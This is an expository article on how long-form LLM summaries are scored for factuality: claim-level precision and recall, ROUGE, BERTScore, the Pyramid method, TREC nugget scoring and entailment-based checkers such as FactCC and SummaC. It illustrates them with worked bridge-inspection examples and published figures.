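# Claim-level factuality metrics for long-form LLM summaries: precision, recall, omissions and unsupported additions

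## What claim-level precision and recall measure

Claim-level factuality metrics score a summary by checking each of its statements against another text. The two main measures are precision, the share of the summary's statements that the other text supports, and recall, the share of the important facts that the summary conveys. Researchers apply these metrics mostly to the output of large language models (LLMs), and they are most useful for long output, such as a summary of a patient's hospital notes. Such a summary can contain forty correct statements and one wrong one, and a single overall grade won't show which is wrong. Scores that count shared words have the same problem, since a summary with one wrong date shares nearly all its words with a correct one.

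### Splitting, checking, counting

The source of a summary is the document or set of documents it condenses. A claim, which many papers call an atomic fact, is a short statement of one piece of information that a reader can check by itself. The sentence "The bridge closed on 3 March because of a crack in a pier" contains at least two claims, one about the date and one about the cause. Splitting a text into claims is usually called decomposition, and an LLM normally does it by following written instructions. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) told their model to put one subject and one main relation, event or value in each claim, to keep numbers, dates and negations, and to include enough context for the claim to stand alone.

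A verifier, which may be a model or a person, then compares each claim with a reference. The reference is whatever the summary is checked against: the source itself, a human-written summary or a list of facts. The possible verdicts come from research on entailment, where one text, if true, makes another true. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people's entailment judgements vary, gives the current definitions. The reference entails a claim if the claim is definitely true given the reference, and contradicts it if the claim is definitely false. If the reference doesn't hold enough information to decide, the label is "neutral". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) used the same three-way split. Workers read the description of a photo and wrote one caption that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely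 false.

Precision and recall test entailment in opposite directions. For precision, the verifier checks whether each claim in the summary follows from the reference, and for recall, it checks whether each key fact follows from the summary. A key fact is a claim that a good summary of the source should contain. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) also limits each key fact to one piece of key information with at most two or three entities. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) counts a key fact as conveyed only if a careful reader who had only that text would be confident that the fact is true. Several sentences may convey a fact together, but a sentence that is merely compatible with the fact does not count.

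The rest is arithmetic:

precision = claims in the summary that the reference supports ÷ all claims in the summary

recall = key facts that the summary conveys ÷ all key facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does, so perfect precision cannot make up for a recall near zero. This matters because precision alone is easy to raise. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that any document entails its own first sentence, so a summary consisting of that sentence would get a perfect score.

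### Two summaries with the same F1

Suppose the source is an inspection report on a road bridge, and an engineer has marked 12 key facts in it. Summary A contains 8 claims. Six convey key facts. The seventh gives the closing date as 13 March instead of 3 March, and the eighth, that the bridge is the oldest in the county, has no support in the report. Summary B contains 18 claims, of which 9 convey key facts and 9 have no support in the report.

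| | Claims | Key facts conveyed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 8 | 6 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Summary B | 18 | 9 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A and B have the same F1 score in the last column, although A omits half of what the engineer marked and half of B's claims are unreliable. This is possible because swapping the values of precision and recall doesn't change F1. A weighted version that treats recall as twice as important as precision gives A 0.54 and B 0.68, while the opposite weighting gives A 0.68 and B 0.54.

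The right weighting of precision and recall depends on what the summary is for. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, put precision first for legal questions, reasoning that wrong legal information can do more damage than a missing detail. For someone deciding whether to reopen the bridge, omitting a crack is at least as serious as including a false claim.

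In the example, each supported claim conveys exactly one key fact, so precision and recall have the same numerator (6 for A, 9 for B). In real data, when an LLM splits two texts into facts independently, one broad fact from one text may match three narrow ones from the other. Dua and colleagues compared an LLM's summaries of hospital stays with physicians' summaries of the same stays. Of the facts supported by the patients' notes, 2,091 of the physicians' had a match in the LLM's summaries, while 3,240 of the LLM's had a match in the physicians'. Precision and recall therefore need separate counts, and Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) define them that way in *RAGChecker*.

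### Which text serves as the reference

Summary A could include a ninth claim, that the inspectors photographed the handrail. The report contains this fact, but the engineer did not mark it as key. A's precision would then be 7/9 (0.78) against the report and 6/9 (0.67) against the list of key facts. Recall would stay at 0.50 in both cases, so adding the claim would raise F1 to 0.61 when precision is measured against the report and lower it to 0.57 when precision is measured against the key facts.

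In practice the gap can be far wider. Das and colleagues tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and then writes an answer from them. They checked the claims in each answer separately against a reference answer that a legal expert had approved and against the retrieved passages. One system, which paired keyword search with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answered English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Its precision was 45.0% against the reference answers and 93.3% against the passages. Most of the claims that counted as errors against the reference answers were additions that the legal text supported. Of all the system's claims, 48.5% were missing from the reference answer but followed from a relevant passage, and only 4.6% had support in neither.

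Ru and colleagues, whose scheme this breakdown follows, still treat such claims as a fault, a sign that the system has picked up noise along with the useful material. The gap can also be more harmful. On French questions about Luxembourg's civil code, 17.9% of the same system's claims had support in neither text.

Using a human-written summary as the reference brings a different problem, because its writer may know things that are not in the source. Dua and colleagues extracted 33,522 facts from physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays and could find support for only 18.8% of them in the earlier notes, the LLMs' only source. The notes supported 65.4% of the facts in Llama-3.3-70B's summaries. Physicians record follow-up plans and medication changes in the discharge summary, often for the first time. A model that reproduced every supported fact and nothing else would still have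 a recall of only 18.8% against the physicians' summaries. Pooled over all the stays, Llama's recall works out at about 8% of all the physicians' facts, or 33% of those supported by the notes. Its precision is about 40% against the physicians' summaries and 65% against the notes.

The 18.8% is probably somewhat low. The verifier required support for every meaningful detail, and when the notes were too long to check at once, a single passage had to support the whole fact. A conclusion that a physician drew from several notes could easily fail that test. But the LLM's facts had to pass the same test, so the rule alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

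A list of key facts avoids some of this if someone writes it while consulting the source. Song and colleagues think people are best suited to write it because they know what matters in medicine or sales. If no such list exists, an LLM can extract one from a human-written summary, but the list will then have the same omissions as the summary and may include information the summary added from outside the source.

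Their method also separates the two kinds of precision, though it counts sentences where other methods count claims. In their example, one of a summary's three sentences is free of factual errors, so the summary's faithfulness is 33%. Two of the three sentences relate to a key fact, for a conciseness of 66%, and the summary covers three of four key facts, for a completeness of 75%. All three numbers are useful because a word-for-word copy of the source scores 1.0 on both precision against the source and recall against the key facts. Only a length limit or precision against the key-fact list would penalize the copy.

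### A misstated fact counts twice

The wrong closing date in summary A counts twice. It is an unsupported addition because the report contradicts it, and an omission because the summary doesn't give the true date, which is a key fact. Summary A therefore has two unsupported additions and six omissions, but only seven separate faults.

*Doing Named Entity Recognition?* (Manning, 2006) described the same effect in programs that find names in a text and label them as people, places or organisations. A wrong label lowers both precision and recall, while an unmarked name lowers only recall, so a program tuned for F1 will tend to leave doubtful names unmarked. On one standard test, over two thirds of the errors by Manning's own system counted at least twice.

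Summary A's F1 is 0.60 with the wrong date, 0.63 with no date and 0.70 with the correct date. Including a date therefore raises F1 on average whenever the chance of it being right is better than about one in three. This is a weaker incentive to leave out uncertain claims than Manning's argument might suggest.

Manning also thought the double penalty was perverse, because a name with slightly wrong boundaries is usually more useful than no name. That argument is harder to make for summaries, because a reader given the wrong closing date is less likely to look it up than a reader given no date. The count of omissions is misleading, though, because it combines facts the summary never mentions with facts it gets wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a scheme for scoring image captions, avoids this by assigning one type to each difference between a caption and its reference: contradiction, extra information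 or missing fact. Only the last type is included in the count of missing facts.

### Contradicted claims and absent claims

Precision also treats A's two bad claims alike, although the report contradicts the date and contains nothing on whether the bridge is the county's oldest. Jafari and colleagues do the same in their main score, where only supported claims add to precision, but they also report the contradiction rate. In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) suggest scoring an entailed claim as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1. On this scale the original summary A averages 0.63, and it would average 0.75 if both bad claims were neutral.

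Other metrics are more lenient. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) compares AI-written research papers with the originals and treats reasonable extra details as neutral. It counts only contradictions as errors, which can be major, such as a wrong numerical value, or minor, such as loose wording. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts an extra detail as an error only if the image shows it to be false. Depending on the metric, the claim about the oldest bridge could therefore count as an error, score zero or go unpenalized.

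The choice matters because claims absent from the source are much more common than claims that contradict it. Das and colleagues had a legal expert label 838 valid claims from generated answers, and the legal text entailed 579 of them, was neutral on 228 and contradicted 31. Jafari and colleagues, who checked long answers against retrieved documents, also found far more unsupported claims than contradicted ones. Contradictions were most frequent in biographies, where an error such as a wrong birth year directly contradicts the record. Giving the model a good source also seems to reduce contradictions. When Hu and colleagues tested seven LLMs, now some generations old, contradicted claims fell from 25% when the models answered from memory to 13% with retrieved text and 6% with accurate text. Because contradictions are rare, it is hard to assess how well automatic checkers detect them. Das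 and colleagues found that their automatic verifier was particularly weak at detecting contradictions, but 31 examples give only limited evidence of how weak it is.

In earlier work on summaries, Maynez and colleagues classified unsupported content, which the field calls hallucination, by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from the source. These categories are close to contradicted and absent, but they don't always match. For example, one article in their study was about Zac Goldsmith, a British politician who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London, and one system's summary called him a "former London mayoral candidate". The error is intrinsic because the words come from the article, but a verifier might well label the description neutral because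 the article merely fails to confirm it.

Three annotators marked hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, between 73% and 79% of the generated summaries contained at least one hallucination, mostly extrinsic. Those systems are long obsolete, but a more lasting result is that 76.9% of the human-written summaries also contained one. These summaries were the opening sentences of the articles, where journalists put facts that they do not repeat further down. Dua and colleagues ran into much the same problem with discharge summaries six years later.

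### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, whether or not the claims are true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses the term "factual hallucinations" for claims that the source does not entail but world knowledge supports. For example, the article about Goldsmith never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one of the generated summaries both include the correct year, 2016. Similarly, summary A would lose precision for claiming that the bridge is the oldest in the county, even if that is true.

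A claim can also be false but faithful to its source. If the inspection report misprints the repair cost and a summary copies the figure, checking the summary against the report won't catch the error. Jafari and colleagues check claims against Wikipedia and search results, which comes closer to testing for truth but still measures agreement with the pages the search returned.

Researchers disagree about how heavily to penalize a summary for adding true claims that its source does not support. Maynez and colleagues considered additions acceptable if they were correct and made the summary better, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. Their own data offered little support for that view at the time, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they checked were false. That figure can't be assumed to hold for current models, which have much more background knowledge to draw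 on. But a physician who cannot trace a statement back to the patient's notes has no quick way to tell whether it is correct or invented. For such readers, there is a good case for scoring against the source, even though this marks some true statements as unsupported.

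## Word overlap and hand-marked content units, 2003 to 2004

In the early 2000s no program could reliably check a claim against a source. Researchers scored machine summaries by comparing them with human-written summaries of the same documents. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had judges estimate how much of a human-written summary each machine summary covered. Lin (2004) wrote in *ROUGE* that judging on that scale, along with a few questions about language quality, would take over 3,000 hours. Lin proposed counting the words shared by the machine and human summaries, which needs no judge. In the same year two researchers at Columbia University published the Pyramid method, which still uses judges but gives them smaller and easier decisions.

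### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the summary under test:

ROUGE-N = Σ Count_match(n-gram) ÷ Σ Count(n-gram)

Both sums run over the n-grams of the reference. Count is how often an n-gram occurs there, and Count_match is how many of those occurrences the tested summary can match. Because the denominator comes from the reference, ROUGE-N is a form of recall. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the tested text gives precision.

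The example reference, "The bridge closed on 3 March because of a crack in a pier", has 13 words and 12 pairs of adjacent words.

| Sentence under test | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on 13 March because of a crack in a pier. | No | 12/13 = 0.92 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| The bridge closed on 3 March, but not because of a crack in a pier. | No | 13/13 = 1.00 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 13/13 = 1.00 |
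| A cracked pier led to the closure of the bridge on 3 March. | Yes | 8/13 = 0.62 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 5/13 = 0.38 |

Both false sentences score higher than the true one on all three measures, and the sentence with the added "not" gets a perfect score on two of them. Lin also tested a version that reduces words to their stems, so that "cracked" matches "crack", but this raises the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 score only to 0.69. Another version drops very common words, which usually include "not", so it could score the negated sentence even higher.

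Lin knew that word order matters. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first sentence a higher score, 0.75, but still gives 0.50 to the second, which swaps the killer and the victim.

Reporting precision as well doesn't solve the problem. Word precision is 0.92 for the sentence with the wrong date, 0.87 for the negated one and 0.62 for the paraphrase, which loses points for "led", "to" and "closure" although it adds no information. Counts of unmatched words can't recover the facts either. In the sentence with the wrong date, the reference's "3" and the summary's "13" are both unmatched, but the counts don't connect them or show that they concern a closing date.

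In a longer summary, even these traces of the error can disappear. Suppose the summary with the wrong date also mentions 3 lorries, which the reference doesn't mention. The "3" in the reference now has a match, so ROUGE-1 rises to 1.00 even though the date is still wrong and the claim about lorries is unsupported. A claim-level score would record both problems.

ROUGE still became the standard measure because it ranks systems much better than it scores individual summaries. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) compared the average scores of 25 systems over 20 topics. ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.90 with one version of their hand-marked score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Chance differences in wording probably cancel out over many summaries, and systems that pick better content also tend to share more words with the reference summaries. This agreement between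 averages doesn't help a reader find what is wrong with a single summary.

### What embeddings repair

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced BERTScore, which replaces exact word matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with related meanings tend to get similar lists, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how similar they are.

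BERTScore recall = the average, over all words in the reference, of each word's highest similarity to any word in the tested text

Precision is the same average taken over the words of the tested text, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. BERTScore avoids many of the problems that word-matching metrics have with paraphrase. For the reference "people like foreign cars", two older word-matching metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign" and "consumers" with "people".

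BERTScore helps much less with factual errors. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues ranked 560 machine-translated sentences by their similarity to a reference. One translation had "English" where the reference had "the German language". Human judges ranked it 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another had "Tuesday" instead of "Monday", and ranked 413th with the judges and 135th with BERTScore. In an example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier tests in which scores of this type also stayed high after a sentence was negated.

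This is probably because Monday and Tuesday appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are close, and one slightly weaker match barely changes the average over a whole sentence. Better embeddings might widen the gap, but the score would still be an average over words and would not be based on a list of facts.

Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, measured how much of these scores comes from shared information. They used machine summaries from a 2008 evaluation in which experts had marked the phrases that expressed the same information as the human-written summaries. On average, only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore came from matches between such phrases. The ROUGE figure is an upper bound, since a repeated word can be matched in several ways and they chose the one that gave the highest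 percentage. Over half of ROUGE's matches involved words like "the" and "of".

A second count put the share of ROUGE that reflected information at 2.2%, but it required the words of a subject-verb or verb-object pair to match, so it missed facts that were worded differently. The 25% figure is more reliable, and it is low enough to support their conclusion that the scores mostly show whether two texts are about the same topic.

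### The Pyramid method

The DUC judges compared each machine summary with a single human-written summary, which a program had split into clauses. For each clause, they estimated how much of its meaning the machine summary expressed, choosing from 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, objected to both the percentages and the use of a single summary. In an earlier test, judges had agreed with their own previous judgments only 82% of the time. People also choose different content when they summarize, so one person's summary is an arbitrary standard. Under the DUC method, some human-written summaries scored as low as 0.1, while some machine summaries reached 0.5.

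Their alternative starts from several human summaries of the same documents. Annotators look for information that recurs in them and record each piece as a content unit, which is never longer than a clause. Each unit is a key fact, and its importance weight is the number of summary writers who thought it worth including. For example, four summaries of news about the Lockerbie bombing all mentioned that two Libyans had been accused of it, though one used "accused" and the others "indicted", so that unit has a weight of 4. Three of the four gave the year of the indictment, 1991, so that unit has a weight of 3.

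Suppose four engineers each summarise the inspection report on the bridge, and annotators find 12 units in their summaries:

| Weight | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | The bridge is closed. |
| 3 | 3 | A pier has a crack. |
| 2 | 3 | Repairs will take six months. |
| 1 | 5 | The inspectors photographed the handrail. |

Few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, hence the name. The score compares a summary with the best one possible at the same size:

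pyramid score = total weight of the summary's units ÷ highest total weight that the same number of units could have

The highest possible total comes from taking units from the top tier downwards, which for a summary with five units gives 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 15. Suppose summary C contains the top unit, two units of weight 3, one of weight 1 and one that isn't in the pyramid, which counts as zero. Its total is 11, so its score is 11/15. Summary D contains only the five units of weight 1.

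| | Pyramid score | Modified score | Unweighted precision | Unweighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary C | 11/15 = 0.73 | 11/17 = 0.65 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Summary D | 5/15 = 0.33 | 5/17 = 0.29 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

D, which leaves out the closure of the bridge, scores higher than C on unweighted precision and recall, but C scores higher once the weights are applied. Unlike ROUGE, the annotation also shows which facts C lacks and how many of the four engineers included each.

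The modified score in the table comes from Nenkova and colleagues. They regard the original score as close to precision because it rates only the units a summary contains, so a very short summary can score well. The modified score is closer to recall because it divides by the best total possible for a summary with as many units as the average human summary, here six units with a total weight of 17.

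In the original score, a unit outside the pyramid has no weight but makes the summary larger, which raises the total the summary has to match. The penalty is the same whether the unit is false or is true but missing from the reference summaries. In the modified score, such a unit does not affect the score. This made annotation easier, because annotators no longer had to split up material that matched no unit, which many had reported being unsure how to do. The modified score also separated systems better at DUC 2005, but it allowed a summary to contain any number of unsupported additions without losing points.

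The method needs several human summaries to be reliable. With only one, the score of the same test summary could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on whose summary served as the reference. Nenkova and colleagues used pyramids built from nine summaries as the standard and counted how often smaller pyramids gave a different answer about which of two summaries was better, or whether they were equal. They treated score differences below 0.06 as meaningless. The error rate was 35% with one human summary, 14% with four and 10% with five, and they recommended using four or five. Other researchers, who wanted the full ranking to stay nearly unchanged, found that 20 to 30 were needed.

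Annotators also have to agree on the units. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. When Nenkova and Passonneau independently marked units in the same four human summaries, their alpha was 0.81. At DUC 2005, volunteers with little training matched machine summaries against finished pyramids, and alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 over six topics. Even so, the resulting scores differed between annotators by only about 0.06 on average.

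### Definition questions and the length allowance

A year before the Pyramid method, NIST ran into the problem of additions while testing programs that answer questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", where a good answer is a small summary. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a 25-question pilot of the method that NIST then adopted at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). For each question, an assessor read all the systems' answers and listed "information nuggets", facts that a person could judge as either present in an answer or not. The assessor marked the nuggets that a good answer must include as vital, then looked for every nugget in every answer.

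Recall was then simple to compute, because the list fixed the denominator. Precision needed the total number of facts in each answer, including those not on the list, and the assessors found counting these unworkable. Voorhees gives the example "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could count as one concept or as four (he stars in it, it airs on Sunday, ABC made it, it is a remake). Nobody had a rule for splitting text into claims, and without one the denominator of precision has no definite value.

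NIST used length instead. Each answer received an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget it contained, vital or not:

recall = vital nuggets in the answer ÷ all vital nuggets

precision = 1 if the answer is no longer than its allowance, otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

For an answer that exceeds its allowance, the precision formula simplifies to allowance ÷ length. Non-vital nuggets add to the allowance but not to recall, so including or omitting one is harmless. The constant β sets how much more recall counts than precision. It was 5 in the pilot and in TREC 2003. Voorhees calls this value arbitrary, though it also reflected how crude the precision measure was. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reports that by the following year the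 organisers had decided that 5 favoured recall too heavily and lowered it to 3.

With β at 5, an answer with perfect recall and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.96, while one with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.51. With β at 3, the scores are 0.91 and 0.53. In the pilot, a system that gave terse answers, averaging 165 characters, ranked fourth with β at 5 and first when precision counted for more.

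For the Reeve question, the assessor listed six nuggets, three of them vital. One system's answer contained two vital nuggets and one other, for a recall of 2/3 and an allowance of 300 characters. The answer is only about 170 characters long, so its precision is 1, even though it includes the meaningless fragment "the name attraction" and the line about "Rear Window". At β = 5 the F score is 0.68. The allowance limits padding but doesn't check whether the extra material is true, so a false statement of the same length would not have lowered the score either.

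Another weakness of the nugget lists was that assessors drew them up mostly from the systems' own answers. As Nenkova and colleagues point out, a nugget that appears in many answers therefore isn't necessarily important, and one person's opinion determined which nuggets counted as vital. The scores were also noisy. According to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, two systems in the 2003 evaluation had to differ by 0.1 on a set of 50 questions for 95% confidence that one was better, and few did.

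Lin and Demner-Fushman tried to automate the matching step, which assessors had done by hand and researchers now often give to language models. Their program counted shared words separately for each nugget. If three of a nugget's four words appeared together in one passage of the answer, the nugget scored 3/4. This reproduced the official ranking of systems somewhat better than ROUGE did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.79 on the 2004 data. Even with crude matching, the list of facts was useful because it showed which nuggets an answer seemed to lack. But a passage could still score high if it changed a number or added a "not".

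### From expert annotators to crowd workers

The Pyramid method was too laborious for most research projects. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, made a cheaper version, LitePyramids, for untrained online workers. Two workers each copied eight short factual statements from every human-written summary. Filtering left roughly 51 statements per topic, and the method used a random sample of 32. Five workers then judged whether each sampled statement followed from the machine's summary, and the majority judgment was used.

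LitePyramids does not merge equivalent units, so it has no explicit weights. Instead, a fact that several people included is more likely to be in the sample, perhaps more than once. System scores had correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 with the original Pyramid scores on two DUC datasets. Evaluating one system on 20 topics cost $108. Shapira and colleagues gave no overall figure for agreement between workers, but they found that the sample missed important facts on some topics, which lowered scores unfairly.

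By then, researchers had moved to news datasets with only one human summary per article, so units could no longer be weighted by how many human summaries contained them. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, adapted LitePyramids to this setting. They wrote the units themselves, limited each to two or three entities, and had four workers judge every summary. Agreement between workers (alpha) was 0.66 after they removed, for each document, the worker who disagreed most with the majority.

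Their published example shows how generous such judgements can be. The human summary of a football report yielded 13 units, and the workers found seven in a machine's summary, for a recall of 0.54. One of the seven was that Bayern Munich "progressed in the competition". The machine's summary gives the score and describes the celebrations, but it doesn't mention that the team went through to another round. A reader might guess this, but the unit would fail a strict entailment test. The same summary adds that the match took place at the Allianz Arena. No unit covers this, so nobody had to check it.

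*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, RoSE, has about 22,000 annotated summaries from 28 systems on three datasets. The researchers wrote "atomic content units", each built around one fact that needs no further splitting, and crowd workers who had passed a test looked for them in the machine summaries. Agreement between the workers (alpha) was 0.75. RoSE was still in use in 2025, when *PreSumm*, a study of which documents are hard to summarise, took the benchmark's unit scores as the correct answers.

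The unit score in RoSE is again a recall, so longer summaries have an advantage. On one dataset, the human summaries averaged 55 words and those of a system called GSum averaged 78. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second score, which multiplies recall by a penalty when a summary is longer than its reference. This lowers GSum's score from 44.5% to 34.9%. Like the TREC solution, it uses length in place of a count of additions. They also had people rate summaries without seeing the human-written one. Those ratings had almost no correlation with the unit-based results, but they correlated strongly with how much the raters liked a summary without having seen the article, which in turn correlated with length.

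Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to define one using grammar. For each verb in the human summary, workers write short questions, such as who did something and what they did it to, and each question-answer pair is one unit. A sentence about a British firm developing a vaccine yields one unit for the firm and another for the vaccine. A machine summary that mentions the vaccine's development but not the firm gets credit for one of these units, whereas it would get no credit under RoSE. Such partial matches occurred for 21% of the verbs they checked. The method produces 17 units per summary, compared with 11 in RoSE. Its alpha is 0.74.

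| Hand-marked units | Typical number of units | Judges | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid at DUC 2005 (Nenkova and colleagues) | 88 to 171 per topic | 2 volunteers | 0.49 to 0.68 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 10.5 per summary | 4 crowd workers | 0.66 |
| RoSE (Liu and colleagues) | 11 per news summary | 3 crowd workers | 0.75 |
| QAPyramid (Zhang, Wan and colleagues) | 17 per summary | 3 crowd workers | 0.74 |

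These figures aren't strictly comparable. The DUC annotators worked on 250-word summaries of many documents and had to find the matching passages themselves, and their alpha gives partial credit for near agreement. Still, crowd workers answering yes or no about one small fact seem to agree at least as well as volunteers did using a full pyramid. This finding carried over to later automatic metrics, including FActScore, which borrowed the idea of small content units to measure precision.

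The QAPyramid data also show how misleading word overlap had become by the time LLMs were writing summaries. On 50 news articles, GPT-4 had a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.13, while BRIO, an older system trained on the dataset the articles came from, had 0.24. Their scores on hand-marked units were almost equal, at 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.56 for BRIO, because GPT-4 conveyed about as many of the facts, though in different words.

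Carefully written units may be unnecessary for ranking systems, though. Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, used an automatic entailment model to check summaries for either human-written units or whole sentences from the human summaries, and compared the results with human Pyramid scores. With scores averaged by system, the correlations were 0.95 to 0.99 with units and 0.93 to 0.97 with sentences. The gap was larger when they compared individual summaries of the same article. On a dataset where the human summaries averaged 21 words, the correlation was 0.70 with human-written units, 0.58 with units written by GPT-4 and 0.37 with sentences. Each sentence there held more than two units on average, so a summary that conveyed only one of them could get no credit for the sentence. The entailment model had been trained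 on human-written units, which may slightly inflate their correlations.

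## Checking a summary against its source by entailment, from 2019

The crowd workers behind RoSE and QAPyramid checked whether machine summaries contained facts from human-written summaries. This measures recall and requires new judgements for every new summary. From 2019, researchers began using entailment models to check whether the source supports what a summary contains. This measures precision against the source and needs no human-written summary, but it does not detect omissions.

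### From probabilities to a verdict

An entailment model takes two texts, a passage from the source and a claim or sentence from the summary. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for the passage entailing the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. For the passage "The bridge closed on 3 March because of a crack in a pier", a model might return these invented values:

| Claim | Entailed | Neither | Contradicted |
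|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March. | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The bridge closed on 13 March. | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The bridge is the oldest in the county. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| The bridge closed because it was unsafe. | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

A claim counts as supported if its probability in the first column is above a threshold. At the common threshold of 0.5, the first and last claims are supported. At 0.8, only the first is. Both thresholds mark the contradicted date and the absent claim about the county as unsupported, without distinguishing between them, because the rule ignores the other two columns.

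Researchers usually grade such verdicts by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported items the checker accepts and the share of unsupported items it rejects. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%, even on a dataset where 90% of the summaries are supported.

### Whole articles or single sentences

In an early test, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, 2019) evaluated two models, one trained on standard entailment data and the other on fact-checking data. Both scored about 52%, hardly better than guessing. Such training data mostly pairs one short sentence with another, whereas a summary sentence may combine several parts of an article, and a source sentence may contain a "he" or "it" that only makes sense in context. They therefore built FactCC, which compares each summary sentence with the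 entire article.

Human labels for training would have cost too much, so the researchers generated the training data with a program. It took sentences from news articles as correct claims and made more by translating them into another language and back. It made incorrect claims by swapping a name, number or pronoun for another, or by adding or removing a "not". FactCC reached 74% on 503 real summary sentences that the researchers had labelled themselves.

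It was much weaker on other data. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, measured 76% for FactCC on its own test set but 58% on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. They also thought that the earlier entailment models had failed for a simpler reason: researchers had given whole documents to models that had learned from single sentences. Their method, also called SummaC, runs the model on every pair of source sentence and summary sentence. In their example, the entailment probabilities for a four-sentence source and a three-sentence summary are:

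| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest value in each column measures the strongest support in the source for that summary sentence. The third sentence correctly gets almost none, because it contains the error. The simpler version of SummaC averages these three maximums to get 0.67. When the same model received the whole document and summary at once, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment and failed to detect the error.

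A single high value can be a fluke, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, learns to compute a score from the distribution of all the values in a column. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% over six datasets, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version and 69.4% for the best earlier method.

Laban and colleagues then varied the size of the pieces. The figures below are balanced accuracies for the simpler version with two entailment models. One was trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and the other on both MNLI and VitaminC, which contains closely related pairs with different labels.

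| Unit of the source | Unit of the summary | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole document | Sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |
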